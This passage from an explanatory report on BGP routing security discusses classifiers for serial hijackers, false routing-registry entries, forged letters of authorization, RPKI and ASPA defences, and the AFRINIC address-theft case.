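The researchers turned these traits into 52 numerical features and used them to train a classifier, a program that sorts networks into two groups. The classifier consists of decision trees, each of which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to a network, such as whether its median announcement lasted less than a certain number of days, and then assigns it to one of the groups.

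With only 23 known hijackers to learn from, a tree can easily fit those particular networks rather than hijackers in general. The researchers therefore used "extremely randomised" trees, which choose their cut-off points at random instead of fitting them closely to the examples. They also balanced the two groups by generating artificial hijackers that resembled the real ones. The final classifier combines the votes of 34 sets of 500 trees, each set trained on a different mixture of real and artificial examples.

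Each tree trains on a random sample of the examples, so the researchers could test it on the rest. The classifier flagged every known hijacker, a recall of 100%. Of the 29 networks it flagged, 23 were known hijackers, a precision of 79.3%. The other six were legitimate. Two belonged to Verisign, which sells protection against denial-of-service attacks. Two had announced blocks only for a short time and were no longer active. The last two were hosting companies whose irregular announcements the researchers couldn't explain.

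The perfect recall is probably an overestimate. A tree tested on a real hijacker may have been trained on artificial hijackers derived from it, which would have made the test easier.

### The 934 flagged networks

The researchers then ran the classifier on the 19,103 networks that had announced at least ten IPv4 blocks. It flagged 934 of them (4.9%), including some that were plainly not hijackers.

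The classifier flagged 114 private AS numbers. Networks use these numbers internally, and they appear in the global routing table when somebody misconfigures a router. The classifier also flagged all nine single-digit AS numbers. Operators sometimes repeat their own number in a path to make the route look longer and so less attractive, and a typing error can add a stray digit that looks like the origin. The company that held AS5 had gone out of business 20 years earlier, but its number kept reappearing because of such mistakes.

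Another 18 were attack-protection companies, which announce their customers' blocks with permission. The researchers had a list of 29 such networks, so the classifier flagged more than half of them.

That left 793 flagged networks. Spamhaus had listed 84 of these (10.6%) as controlled by spammers, hijackers and other criminals, compared with 1.1% of the networks that the classifier had not flagged. Of the flagged networks, 38.3% announced at least one address block while it was on a separate spam blocklist. The classifier therefore picks out a group with much more abuse than usual. But spam isn't proof of hijacking, and most of the 793 weren't on Spamhaus's list. Another 21 of the flagged networks ranked among the internet's 1,000 largest by the number of networks they serve, and the researchers thought these were probably false alarms.

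AS19529, one of two new suspects the researchers examined more closely, steadily announced a handful of blocks until April 2016, then stopped. It resumed in November 2017 with 31 blocks and had almost 60 by the end of the year, although nobody had updated its registry record since 2012. Around the same time, new entries in RIPE's database listed it as the origin of blocks that belonged to an institution in ARIN's region. The institution complained that the entries were false and that AS19529 had hijacked its blocks. This looks much like the takeover of an abandoned network.

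AS134190 first appeared in July 2016 with a single address block. A year later it was announcing more than 30 blocks at once during bursts of activity, with almost ten changes a day. A commercial monitoring service reported 11 possible hijacks by the network in late 2018 and early 2019, but the researchers found no public complaints.

### The same method with one snapshot a day

In *Serial BGP Hijackers* (2024), Jaw, Müller and colleagues repeated the study using one snapshot a day, taken at midnight UTC. This was 99.6% less data than the original study used, according to APNIC's *Serial BGP hijackers* (2024). The main differences between hijackers and legitimate networks were still visible. The team then trained its own classifier on the same 23 hijackers and 217 legitimate networks and applied it to announcements from 2019 to November 2023.

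| | 2014–2018 | 2019–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshots | Every five minutes | One a day |
| Features | 52 | 44 |
| Precision on known networks | 79.3% | 97% |
| Recall on known networks | 100% | 75% |
| Networks tested | 19,103 | 10,622 |
| Networks flagged | 934 | 766 |
| Private AS numbers | 114 | 14 |
| Single-digit AS numbers | 9 | 5 |
| Attack-protection companies | 18 | 14 |
| On Spamhaus's list of networks | 84 | 8 |

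Jaw and colleagues chose a classifier with higher precision because a false accusation could do serious damage. As a result, it missed about a quarter of the known hijackers.

Both classifiers flagged 279 of the same networks, which made up 36% of the newer list. The researchers called this reasonable agreement. The overlap is far more than chance would produce, but nearly two thirds of the networks on the newer list were not on the older one. Some of that difference must be real change, because the lists cover different years. Some may be due to the different features and sampling, and the published figures don't separate the two.

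Far fewer of the flagged networks were on Spamhaus's list the second time. However, 84 of them had announced blocks at a time when those blocks were on Spamhaus's lists of hijacked or criminal address space. (That this number matches the 84 networks in the earlier study is a coincidence.)

A daily snapshot misses most hijacks that last only a few hours. Jaw and colleagues argued that this mattered little because serial hijackers mostly keep blocks for longer than a day. AS197426, Bitcanal's main network, for example, had announced only 0.11% of its blocks for a day or less. But they probably calculated that figure from the daily snapshots, in which case they can't tell from it how many shorter announcements they missed. Vervier and colleagues had found that most of their suspected hijacks lasted less than a day. Because the snapshots miss most short hijacks, the conclusion that serial hijacking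 had not increased since 2019 applies only to longer ones.

The researchers also followed up the original 23 hijackers. By the end of 2022, nine were still active, and the median number of blocks they announced each day had risen from 30 to 131. Registries had taken back 12 of the other AS numbers and reassigned eight of them, possibly to new owners. The last two were still registered but announced no blocks. Jaw and colleagues suggested that the nine were still active either because they had been badly managed and somebody had since fixed the problem, or because nobody had punished their hijacking. If the cause was bad management, some of the examples used to train both classifiers were never malicious.

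### How many of the announcements were hijacks?

Neither study counted how many of the flagged networks' announcements were hijacks. In *Quantifying the Proportion of Hijacked Prefixes Among the Identified Prefix Hijackers*, Jaw, Müller and colleagues tried to estimate this by comparing the announcements with ROAs. On average, 22.9% had a ROA that named a different network. The blocks belonged to 2,221 networks across all five registries' regions.

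The figure is an average of five yearly percentages. If all the years are pooled, the share is about a fifth. It also changed a great deal over the period:

| Year | ROA names another network | Valid |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 32.6% | 5.3% |
| 2020 | 35.6% | 10.7% |
| 2021 | 19.7% | 18.0% |
| 2022 | 16.8% | 18.3% |
| 2023 | 9.8% | 54.3% |

Most of the remaining announcements had no ROA, and the rest were for smaller blocks than the ROA allowed. By 2023, more than half of the announcements from the flagged networks were valid. Registration fraud is very unlikely to explain over 15,000 valid announcements in one year, so many of these networks were probably announcing blocks with permission.

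Li and colleagues showed that mistakes explain nearly all invalid blocks, so the invalid announcements can't be read as a count of hijacks. Out-of-date ROAs for leased space are a common mistake, and mistakes that involve a third-party broker take two to five times longer to fix than a network's internal errors. Still, 9.8% is high compared with the routing table as a whole, where less than 1% of blocks were invalid in 2023 and early 2024. The comparison is rough, because networks that often change blocks build up more errors in a yearly count, but the flagged networks were clearly unusual.

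The network AS33696 looked suspicious in the routing data, but Jaw and colleagues couldn't determine its intent. On an average day, 82% of its announcements were invalid. Most of its blocks belonged to 64 other networks, with 54% from RIPE NCC's region, 30% from ARIN's, 12% from AFRINIC's and the rest from the other two regions. Those shares give a Gini coefficient of about 0.53, lower than for at least three quarters of the networks flagged in 2019. AS33696 has since gone out of operation.

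Closer study of the two earlier suspects was also inconclusive. Jaw and colleagues found that 41.6% of AS19529's blocks were also announced by three other networks, at least one of which had a customer-provider relationship with it. The arrangement could be legitimate, though it doesn't explain the institution's complaint. AS134190 shared 45.9% of its blocks with about 15 networks in three regions and had no such relationship with any of them. The researchers considered this suspicious but not conclusive.

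### How much a flag proves

The share of hijackers among the 934 flagged networks was probably much lower than the classifier's 79.3% precision on the training examples, because about one in ten of those examples was a hijacker and hijackers are much rarer on the real internet. Testart and colleagues guessed that they make up less than 1% of all networks. At 1%, the 19,103 tested networks would include 191 hijackers. Even if the classifier found every one, 743 of the 934 flagged networks, about 80%, would be innocent.

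The guess is loose, however, because it covered all 75,000 or so networks in the routing table, most of which had announced fewer than ten blocks. If every hijacker had announced at least ten, as many as 750 of the 19,103 networks could be hijackers, and most of the flags could be right. The real precision can't be worked out without investigating a representative sample of the flagged networks, most of which remain unverified.

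The choice of innocent examples may also have made the task look easier than it is. Members of a routing security scheme and famous companies are likely to run their networks carefully. A small, badly run host may have more in common with the 23 hijackers than with these organisations, and the classifier had few such hosts to learn from.

Research on individual hijacks has also been short of examples. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of LLMs in BGP Security*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that earlier detection systems had been tested on at most 18 real incidents. They used language models to search 13 operators' mailing lists for more, and two experts confirmed 232. BEAM, a detector that had caught all 18 incidents in its original test, caught only 57.67% of the new set. Liu and colleagues suspected that its design was too closely fitted to the few incidents known at the time. BEAM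 judges single events, so the result doesn't carry over directly to the serial-hijacker classifiers, but those rely on only 23 positive examples.

The same paper introduces a detector, RouteLLM, which classified 87.13% of test incidents correctly. In a test with about 1,000 normal routing messages for every bad one, it wrongly flagged 2.15% of the normal messages. Because bad messages were so rare, that means more than 20 false alarms for every bad message, which is hard to reconcile with the reported precision of about 90% unless the researchers calculated it in some other way.

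False alarms are common in hijack detection. Li and colleagues found that 73.4% of the alerts they examined from two public detection systems, Cloudflare Radar and GRIP, concerned harmless routes. Operators who see mostly false alerts may start to ignore the real ones.

### Scores that others act on

Jaw and colleagues suggested publishing a reputation score for every network, so that others could refuse to connect with the worst. The APNIC article proposed that a registry such as RIPE NCC could lead the work. Public pressure helped to disconnect Bitcanal, but operators could check a list of about 130 suspect routes in that case, and a score alone gives them no evidence to check. An innocent host with a bad score could also lose customers or transit. Jaw and colleagues recognised this risk and called for common standards, testing before deployment and a clear, quick appeal process.

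A score also applies to an AS number rather than to the people who run it. A company that receives a reassigned number could inherit a hijacker's reputation, and an operator with several numbers, as Bitcanal had, would have a separate score for each.

Testart and colleagues advised against using their classifier as it stood to generate filters, but thought that, after refinement, its output could be one input to a broader reputation system. They also suggested a more modest use, which was to check a network's history after a complaint to see at once how far the problem extends. This seems the most sensible use, because a person still has to look at the evidence. In Bitcanal's case, it could have provided the count across many victims long before Guilmette compiled it by hand. It is unknown whether the classifier would have flagged Bitcanal in 2014, with fewer than 50 blocks. Earlier detection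 may be possible because some of the features cover only weeks or months, but the study used five years of data.

### Hijackers who change their behaviour

Testart and colleagues warned that hijackers could adjust their announcements to avoid the traits the classifier uses. A hijacker who kept a few blocks from one region for a long time would look more legitimate, but would also be stuck with addresses already on blocklists.

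Detectors that learn from public routing data have a further weakness, because anyone with a network can add false routes to that data. *Is Crunching Public Data the Right Approach to Detect BGP Hijacks?* tested this in simulations against BEAM and another detector, DFOH, both of which look for unusual paths. A handful of false announcements made in advance could skew the detectors' baseline for normal paths, so that a later hijack no longer looked unusual. The paper did not test the serial-hijacker classifiers, but they use the same kind of public data.

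The classifiers miss hijackers who put someone else's AS number at the end of the path, as the attacker in the Link Telecom case did. If a hijacker used the same false origin for many unrelated address blocks, the classifiers might flag the innocent holder of that number instead.

Better route filtering also makes hijacks harder to find in routing data. A typical invalid block now appears in so few feeds that the 2019 study's visibility rule would remove most hijacks of blocks that have a ROA. Some of those hijacks may still do harm. *Understanding the Stealthy BGP Hijacking Risk in the ROV Era* (2026) estimates that when only some networks reject invalid routes, "stealthy" hijacks succeed in 14.1% of the cases it modelled.

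### Tenants who look like hijackers

Leasing is probably the hardest problem for these classifiers, because an honest tenant can show nearly all the traits of a serial hijacker. A hosting company that rents its address space may announce blocks from several registries, keep each for a few months and then replace it. When a lease changes hands, the old and new tenants may briefly announce the same block, as happened in the Bulgarian case.

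*Sublet Your Subnet* (Du, Fontugne and colleagues, 2024) compared leased blocks with a list of 957 suspected serial hijackers, apparently the 934 flagged networks plus the original 23. Those networks originated 13.3% of leased blocks but only 3.1% of other blocks. Hijackers may have started renting addresses, or the list may include many hosting providers that had been renting them all along. Testart also co-wrote this paper, which cites the 2019 study when noting that researchers may mistake some leasing for routing attacks.

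The overlap between leasing and hijacking in routing data is likely to grow. *The Threat Landscape of IP Leasing in the RPKI Era* (Li, Xu and Chung) shows that the number of leased blocks rose from about 35,000 to 45,000 in four years. More routing data won't distinguish a network that leases many blocks from a hijacker if both announce the same kinds of blocks for the same length of time. A transit provider that sees a worrying routing history can ask the customer for proof of its leases and confirm them with the registered holders.

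## Forged letters and unchecked routing records

Before a transit provider carries a new customer's block, it may ask for a letter of authorization, look the block up in a routing registry, or make no check. Beecher (2023), in *Your Input Needed*, recalled working with about 20 transit providers over a decade and could think of only one that required a letter. The others used registry data or made no check. Gert Doering, replying to Friaças (2024), in *Is the LoA DoA for Routing?*, wrote that Doering's own network had never used paper letters and had relied on RIPE's route objects for about 20 years, and later on ROAs as well. But Hawker (2024), in *Why are paper LOAs still used?*, wanted to contact a hosting provider that accepted only letters.

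A letter is weak evidence because anyone can write one. Slides from a talk at APRICOT 2024, an Asia-Pacific conference for network operators, describe letters as extremely easy to falsify and impossible to check automatically. The holder can revoke a letter only by sending another.

A letter of authorization becomes weaker evidence as companies pass it along. Jon Lewis, quoted in Koch's *LoA (Letter of Authorization) for Prefix Filter Modification?* (2008), asked how a carrier was supposed to verify a letter that a customer had faxed to him and he had faxed on. He called the practice an "illusion of added security" that mainly protected the provider from blame. Erculiani's *Carriers need to independently verify LOAs* (2021) argued that providers who accepted letters blindly could be liable for the harm, but that nobody could put a price on that risk without a precedent, so it "might as well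 not exist".

### Two letters, 2012 and 2021

When Altus's former customer submitted a forged letter in 2012, public records already contradicted it. ARIN had allocated all three /20 blocks directly to Altus, and several routing registries listed Altus's own network as their origin, according to Williams. The provider could have discovered this with a quick lookup or a call to Altus.

Once the provider had accepted the letter, Altus had to persuade companies with which it had no contract. David Conrad, replying in the same thread, described an earlier case in which a national telephone company refused to withdraw a customer's announcement even after the registry and the rightful holder had both complained, saying it had a contract with its customer but not with them. By the end of the second day, Altus had recovered much of its service because its own /24 announcements had a shorter path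 than the hijacker's, but Williams was still "jumping through hoops" with the transit providers.

A provider caught the second letter before opening its filter. In March 2021 it emailed Brian Turnbow, an operator quoted by Beckman (2021) in *an IP hijacking attempt*, to ask him to confirm the letter. The letter authorised a network he had no connection with to announce a /23 that belonged to his company. Turnbow told the provider that the letter was invalid and publicly thanked the employee who had checked it.

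Beckman suggested that the letter might just contain a typing error. He thought it unlikely that any provider would approve a forgery that the holder could so easily disprove, since the purpose of a letter was to let providers check with the holder. The Altus case shows that providers sometimes do approve such forgeries. But Beckman was right about the purpose of a letter, and the provider in 2021 didn't need to know whether the letter was forged or mistaken, because one email to the holder settled the matter either way.

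Turnbow's company also had ROAs for its addresses, so the announcement would have been invalid if the provider had let it through. In 2012 this protection was mostly not yet in place, and McPherson (2012) replied to Williams that resource certification and origin validation "sure would be nice here".

### How a false entry opens a filter

A provider that automatically builds its filters from routing registries avoids paperwork, but it may still be accepting customers' claims to address space without verifying them. If its script reads a database that doesn't check entries, a customer can add the entry that lets its own announcement through.

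Du and colleagues describe two such hijacks. For about 45 days around the end of 2020, AS207427 announced three blocks belonging to the University of California, San Diego. RADB, the largest of the unchecked databases, contained route objects that listed AS207427 as the origin. The network's transit provider compared the announcements with RADB, found a match and passed them on. RADB deleted the false record after the university contacted it.

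The other hijack, in August 2022, targeted users of Celer Network, a cryptocurrency service that ran its website on Amazon's servers. The attacker placed two false entries in a smaller database called ALTDB. The first correctly listed Amazon's network as the origin of the address block. The second was a list of networks that made Amazon look like a customer of AS209243. Providers use such lists to identify a customer's own customers, and a filter built from this one would accept Amazon's addresses from AS209243. The attacker redirected visitors to a phishing page and stole about $235,000.

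### 34,199 irregular entries

To find out how common such entries were, Du and colleagues collected daily copies of the routing registries from November 2021 to May 2023. RADB contained 1,542,724 different route objects over that period, covering about 1.2 million blocks. The researchers compared them with the databases run by the five regional registries, and then with the routing table:

| Step | Blocks remaining |
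|---|---|
| All blocks in RADB | 1,218,946 |
| Also listed in a regional registry's database | 249,725 |
| RADB's origin has no known link to the one listed there | 150,402 |
| Announced during the period | 59,024 |
| Origins in RADB and in the routing table only partly agree | 23,353 |

The last group corresponded to 34,199 route objects, which the researchers called irregular. They focused on this group because more than one network usually claimed each block, a common sign of a hijack.

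Most of these entries turned out to be legitimate. When the researchers checked them against ROAs, 20,523 (60%) matched. Another 4,082 conflicted with a ROA that named a different network, 144 were for smaller blocks than the ROA allowed, and 9,450 had no ROA to compare with. The researchers then dropped every entry whose network also appeared among the 20,523, on the assumption that such a network was unlikely to be malicious. That left 6,373 suspicious entries, about 0.4% of everything in RADB. (The conference slides by Du and colleagues give 4,266 at this stage. That may be a misprint for 4,226, the number of entries that conflicted with a ROA.)

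Networks on the 2019 list of suspected serial hijackers had registered 5,581 of the 34,199 irregular entries. That count isn't limited to the 6,373 suspicious entries, so it doesn't show that hijackers registered most of those. The 5,581 entries came from 168 networks, including a small American internet provider and a European host with over 100 customers. The list probably includes many innocent networks.

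IPXO, a leasing company, accounted for 10,408 of the irregular entries, or 30.4%. When a holder leases out a block, the tenant's network needs a route object to get through filters, so the leasing company adds one to RADB. This creates a mismatch if the regional registry's database still lists the holder's network or a previous tenant's. ROAs for leased blocks become out of date in much the same way. IPXO had registered entries for 738 networks with no visible business relationship between them. Some of those networks announced blocks for ten minutes and others for more than 500 days, and some of the entries existed for only five days. These patterns are consistent with lawful renting, but they don't show what the tenants did with the addresses, which Du and colleagues said needed further study.

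The figure of 6,373 therefore includes innocent entries, but it could also leave out many false ones. Four fifths of the blocks in RADB had no entry in a regional registry's database, so the method couldn't test them. It also tends to miss squatting, because a squatter's false entry agrees with the routing table if no other network is announcing the block.

ALTDB had far fewer irregular entries, only 11, but the researchers considered a larger share of them highly suspicious, five in all. One covered part of a block belonging to the American carrier Sprint, and a network in the country of Georgia had announced it for 14 hours. The other four covered parts of Verizon's address space, and unrelated networks had announced each of them for less than a day.

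### The July 2025 hijack of LACNIC's addresses

In July 2025 someone deceived a transit provider in order to hijack addresses belonging to LACNIC, the Latin American registry. The public account comes from *RPKI vs Social Engineering Attack* (Sanjaya and Martinez, 2026), a joint presentation by APNIC and LACNIC staff, and from *RPKI vs social engineering* (APNIC, 2026), an article based on it. Neither names the companies involved.

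The attacker impersonated a small Indonesian internet provider, using its letterhead and a domain name similar to its real one. The attacker asked a multinational transit provider to connect the company's network, which the article calls AS X. The multinational set up the connection without verifying the company's identity or who owned the domain. The real company, which bought transit from a local provider, knew nothing about this. It still had its own domain, whereas Link Telecom's domain had expired and its impostor had registered it.

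The attacker then used AS X as a transit network and announced blocks that appeared to come from other networks behind it. LACNIC's addresses were hijacked three times, for about 20 minutes on 9 July, 15 minutes on 10 July and five minutes on 12 July.

LACNIC first heard of the problem from a user whose emails left the server but never arrived. It was late in the evening and looked like a routine fault, so the team left it until the next day. When they looked more closely, they found the unauthorised announcements. LACNIC contacted APNIC, which contacted the Indonesian national registry, which then reached the company that really held AS X.

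Until then, the company that held AS X had been the suspect. AS X had been involved in similar incidents affecting addresses in four of the five registry regions, and investigators took this as evidence that the hijacks were deliberate. They probably were, but the company was another victim, so a reputation score attached to AS X would have penalised the wrong party. The speakers later apologised to the company.

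The multinational ended the attacker's service after the real company reported the fraud. LACNIC had seen no further hijacks after 12 July. Investigators identified a mail server, a web server and a third machine listening on many ports. APNIC interpreted the short bursts as reconnaissance. Neither account mentions spam, and the attacker's purpose is unknown.

RPKI didn't stop the hijack because the attacker put LACNIC's own network number at the end of the path. According to the session chair's report, *Routing Security SIG at APRICOT 2026, Jakarta, Indonesia* (Sweetser, 2026), a ROA existed, but the false route matched it. APNIC adds that generous maximum lengths made the incident larger by letting smaller blocks pass as valid. How far this applied to LACNIC's own addresses is unclear, because the article also calls its advice on maximum lengths general and "not specific to this incident".

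APNIC's other explanation, that too few networks practise route origin validation, is less convincing. A network that rejects every invalid route would still have accepted these announcements if they were valid. LACNIC's version of the article also blames networks for accepting routes that have no ROA. Job Snijders objected to this in a comment on APNIC's version, pointing out that networks are meant to accept such routes indefinitely. Otherwise, a registry error that deleted ROAs could cut off large parts of the internet.

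The main failure was that the multinational didn't check who its customer was. APNIC advises providers to call the contact listed in the registry, check the age of the applicant's domain, and reject letters of authorization altogether. A call to the listed contact would probably have exposed the impostor before the first announcement.

### Which remedy answers which failure

Each of these cases involved a different gap, and no single technical measure closes all of them.

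| Failure | Remedy | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Forged letter or impersonated company | Contact with the registered holder, or a signed authorisation | Someone who controls the registration |
| False routing-registry entry | Filtering of entries against ROAs | Entries for blocks without a ROA |
| Forged origin on a smaller block | A ROA with a tight maximum length | A forged route to exactly the authorised block |
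| Forged connection between networks | Signed lists of permitted transit providers (ASPA) | Paths through networks that have no list |

A loose maximum length in a ROA helped an attacker hijack part of Hetzner's address space in August 2026. The German host had signed a ROA for 162.55.0.0/16 that also permitted every smaller block down to a /24. On 28 August the attacker announced 162.55.80.0/24 with Hetzner's number as the origin, so the route was valid, and there was no competing route. Madory (2026) explains in *Latest BGP Hijack Targets Hosting Software Vendor* that the block included update servers of the software company Softaculous. The attacker used the hijack to obtain a security certificate for the company's domains, then sent some of its customers a malicious update.

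If the ROA had covered only the /16, the /24 would have been invalid, which makes a large practical difference. In September, IPinfo found that 71% of invalid announcements from a wrong origin reached only one of the routers that supply public data. The worldwide average for route origin validation was only 26.6% earlier that year, according to APNIC (2026), but validation can still have a strong effect if the networks that validate include the large ones that carry routes between the others.

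ROAs can also clean up the routing registries. By June 2024 both RADB and NTT, which runs another large database, could filter out route objects that conflicted with a ROA, according to a message quoted by Ronan (2024). RADB had introduced its filter about six months earlier, after Du and colleagues collected their data. Such a filter would remove the 4,226 irregular entries that conflicted with a ROA, but not the 9,450 that had none. Marco d'Itri objected in the same thread that filtering misses blocks without a ROA, which were then about half of all blocks and are now about a third. Ronan added that neither a route object nor a ROA helps if an attacker poses as somebody else's network.

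### Signatures in place of letters

A ROA can replace a letter for most purposes. Any provider can verify a ROA automatically, and the holder can withdraw it. The security teams' association FIRST concluded in December 2023 that operators should stop using letters to authorise routing and rely on ROAs instead (quoted in Friaças, 2024).

But a ROA doesn't show who is asking for service. The impostor in the LACNIC case could have pointed to genuine ROAs for the blocks and networks involved. The multinational needed proof that its applicant held AS X.

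An existing standard could provide that proof. *A Profile for RPKI Signed Checklists (RSCs)*, by Snijders, Harrison and Maddison, defines a file in which a holder signs the checksums of other documents, using the certificate for its addresses or network number. A checksum is a short value calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. A provider could ask an applicant to sign its service order this way. An impostor with a copied letterhead and a similar domain couldn't do so without getting into the real holder's RPKI account. The standard is still far from routine, and the Internet Society's *RPKI Signed Checklists* (2025) is subtitled "Exploring the potential for stronger trust models".

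### Signed lists of transit providers

Under Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA), a network signs a list of its transit providers, and other networks check the paths they receive against the list to detect forged ones.

Suppose AS64496 buys transit only from AS64500 and has signed a list naming it as its sole provider. An attacker at AS64511 announces AS64496's block with the path 64511 64496. The origin is correct, so a ROA for the block doesn't help. But a transit provider that receives this path from AS64511 can look up AS64496's list, see that AS64511 isn't on it, and reject the route. The attacker could instead insert the real provider and announce 64511 64500 64496. APNIC (2026) points out that this longer path would attract less traffic, and that the forgery fails if AS64500 has also signed a list.

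*Seventy AS 0 ASPA objects, and the networks behind them* (Zhang, 2026) explains that the check has three possible results for each pair of neighbouring networks: the second network is on the first one's list, it is missing from the list, or the first network has no list. On a route from a customer or peer, every step must lead from a customer to its provider, so one missing entry makes the whole path invalid. If there is no list, the result is unknown and the route gets through.

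The rules are looser for routes a network receives from its provider. Such a path can go up through several providers and down again, with one step between peers at the top. An attacker's false link can pass as that step, so the attacker's own transit provider is in a much better position to catch it than that provider's customers.

In the LACNIC case, the multinational could have rejected the false routes if LACNIC had signed a list and the multinational had been checking routes against it. The multinational's customers could have rejected them only if both LACNIC and the multinational had signed lists. Sweetser's report goes too far in saying that a list from the victim network would have dampened the hijack automatically. In July 2025, neither LACNIC nor APNIC offered its members a way to create these lists.

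A 2026 campaign against Chinese internet providers shows why path checks are becoming more important. According to BGPKIT's *A 2026 BGP Hijack Campaign Against Chinese ISPs* (2026), two networks began in June by announcing 13 /24s under their own AS numbers. None of the blocks had a ROA. From 19 July the attackers kept the genuine origins and inserted one of their networks into the path. On 1 August this affected 1,294 of China Mobile's blocks. BGPKIT at first searched only for false origins, so it wrongly concluded that the campaign had ended on 7 July, when it continued until mid-October. The change of method coincided with China's rapid adoption of ROAs, which may have prompted it, though routing data can't establish the attackers' reasons.

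ASPA is spreading quickly from a very low base. APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026) reports that the number of networks with a signed list rose from 87 at the end of 2024 to 556 a year later. Zhang counted 4,136 by 16 November 2026, roughly 5% of the networks in the routing table. ARIN's *NRO RPKI Program* (2025) says all five registries have committed to supporting ASPA by the end of 2026, but only RIPE NCC, ARIN and APNIC supported it in July. In April a participant in the mailing-list thread *the case for ASPA objects* (2026) was still asking AFRINIC for it on behalf of four members.

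Few networks check the lists yet. APNIC described the level of validation as low in July, and the specification was still a draft in November. Many large transit networks haven't signed their own lists, including nine of the 15 that other networks most often name as their provider. In the August hijack, the route spread widely even though the hosting company in the forged path wasn't on Hetzner's signed list, according to Ipregistry's *A 33-Hour BGP Hijack Passed RPKI, Fooled Let's Encrypt, and Shipped Malware*.

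Someone who takes over an abandoned registration may be able to sign checklists and provider lists as well as ROAs.

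## The AFRINIC insider case

A registry employee can change someone else's registration directly, whereas an outsider has to deceive the registry into changing it. In 2019 AFRINIC, the registry for Africa, investigated unauthorised changes affecting millions of IPv4 addresses. It dismissed Ernest Byaruhanga, one of its longest-serving employees. No court appears to have ruled on the accusations against him.

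Unlike a hijack, this kind of theft passes every check that relies on the registry record. The thief can answer a transit provider as the listed holder, add a matching route object to AFRINIC's own routing registry and, if the holder is eligible for RPKI, sign a genuine ROA. To find the fraud, an outsider has to compare the current record with older evidence, such as archived registry data, company registers and domain registration dates.

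### How Guilmette and Vermeulen traced the blocks

Guilmette, who later compiled the case against Bitcanal, began tracking African address blocks in 2016, when he noticed that some had ended up with marketing firms on other continents. He warned the NANOG list in 2016 and 2017, but "Nobody listened", he wrote in *AFRINIC*, a later message to the list (Guilmette, 2020). In July 2019 he began a fuller investigation with Jan Vermeulen of the South African technology site MyBroadband, which published its first article on the case that September.

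The first sign of an insider involved Infoplan, a South African company that became part of the state IT agency in 1998. According to Krebs on Security (2019), Guilmette found records suggesting that someone had altered official AFRINIC documents to change the ownership of Infoplan's address blocks.

Company and domain records then led to Byaruhanga. AFRINIC hired him in 2004 as its second employee, and he worked as an engineer and IP analyst before becoming policy coordinator, according to MyBroadband's *AFRINIC co-founding engineer resigns* (2019). Ugandan government documents showed that he had registered a company called ipv4leasing after joining AFRINIC. Archived domain records listed him in 2013 as the registrant of two domains connected with the company. Old AFRINIC records linked one of those domains to at least six large blocks in the name of ITC, a defunct company from Cameroon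 that had also traded as Afriq*Access.

Guilmette and Vermeulen alleged that companies tied to Byaruhanga and his family had secretly sold AFRINIC's addresses to almost anyone willing to pay. The documents are good evidence of a serious conflict of interest, but only AFRINIC's internal logs could show who edited its database.

### What AFRINIC found

AFRINIC's own inquiry had started before the press reports. In about March 2019, it received an order, requested by the FBI, from the Supreme Court of Mauritius, where it is based. The order alerted AFRINIC to suspicious activity involving several blocks. In July, its board asked APNIC to help investigate. That December, the board said APNIC's report "confirms some of the allegations" (AFRINIC (2019)).

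A later audit by AFRINIC (2021) concluded that a former hostmaster, an employee who processes registrations, had abused his privileges and taken addresses from AFRINIC's pool for a company he owned, which then sold them. The audit doesn't name him, but its description of the dismissal fits Byaruhanga. Daily Monitor's *Mauritian police probe Ugandan over internet scam* reports that AFRINIC dismissed Byaruhanga for "very serious professional misconduct" after a disciplinary hearing on 13 December 2019. These are an employer's findings, made with help from another registry, not a criminal court's.

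The audit divided the addresses between AFRINIC's free pool, which it had not yet issued to anyone, and legacy space:

| Source of the addresses | Status in late 2020 | Addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Free pool | Reclaimed | 1,060,864 |
| Free pool | Still under review | 1,310,720 |
| Legacy | Suspicious changes reversed | 467,968 |
| Legacy | Moved to a parent organisation | 394,496 |
| Legacy | Disputed or awaiting a decision | 936,704 |
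| **Total** | | **4,170,752** |

AFRINIC's pool lost 2,371,584 addresses, more than three and a half times what it had left in August 2026. The legacy total is 1,799,168, or 1,864,704 with another /16 that appears in one of the audit's charts. News reports usually put the overall figure at about 4.1 million.

More than half of the pool figure comes from blocks registered to two companies, Fiber Grid and LogicWeb. AFRINIC counted these blocks as misappropriated while it was still checking both companies, so their share of the total is less certain than the share from blocks it had already reclaimed.

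### New blocks for dormant organisations

An organisation that wants addresses from AFRINIC normally has to apply, justify the request, pay and sign a contract before AFRINIC registers the block. In the pool cases, someone registered blocks to organisations that had no justification for receiving them.

Several of the names belonged to old organisations with small, genuine holdings. Cape of Good Hope Bank, for example, had a legitimate legacy block of 256 addresses. By December 2019 the entry under its initials, CGHB, also included 466,944 addresses from the pool. Anyone who looked up one of the new blocks would have seen what appeared to be a long-established holder.

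Somebody also marked some of the pool blocks as legacy space before they were sold. AFRINIC doesn't charge legacy holders or require them to sign a contract, so the label would have explained why nobody was paying fees for those blocks.

The audit also looked for the paperwork behind 2,824 blocks registered between 2005 and 2019. Nine had no ticket number, and all nine had gone to Fiber Grid in 2012 and 2013. The missing tickets could mean that someone bypassed the application process or that the records were lost.

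### Altered legacy records

The legacy blocks already had rightful holders, including the City of Cape Town and the mining company Anglo American. Somebody changed the contact details for these blocks. Most of the blocks were dormant, and many of their records had come from ARIN without email addresses or phone numbers, so AFRINIC often had nobody to ask.

Between 2012 and 2015, some of these records gained email addresses at domains that matched the holder's name but were much newer than the holdings. Link Telecom's attacker had to wait for the company's real domain to expire, but someone who can edit the registry record can enter any domain. Guilmette (2020) wrote in a follow-up on the NANOG list that the changes redirected email and phone calls to the thieves or their buyers. Some blocks were resold several times, and the sellers handed over the email domains and apparently the database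 passwords, which made the original holders very hard to trace.

It is less clear who made these changes. The audit attributes the taking of addresses from the pool to the former hostmaster, but not all the changes to legacy records. Guilmette told the Associated Press that Byaruhanga might have acted alone, or that other insiders or even hackers might have been involved (Suderman, Bajak and Muhumuza, *Africa internet riches plundered, contested by China broker*). An outside attack is possible because AFRINIC accepted old passwords protected by weak hashing methods until December 2020, as it explained when it withdrew them. The evidence for an insider is therefore stronger for the pool than for the legacy blocks.

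Guilmette and AFRINIC also disagreed about Infoplan's 264,704 addresses. Guilmette thought they came from the free pool and suspected insiders other than Byaruhanga. AFRINIC's audit treats them as legacy space that Infoplan had historically held, with the rightful holder still to be determined.

### What the addresses were worth

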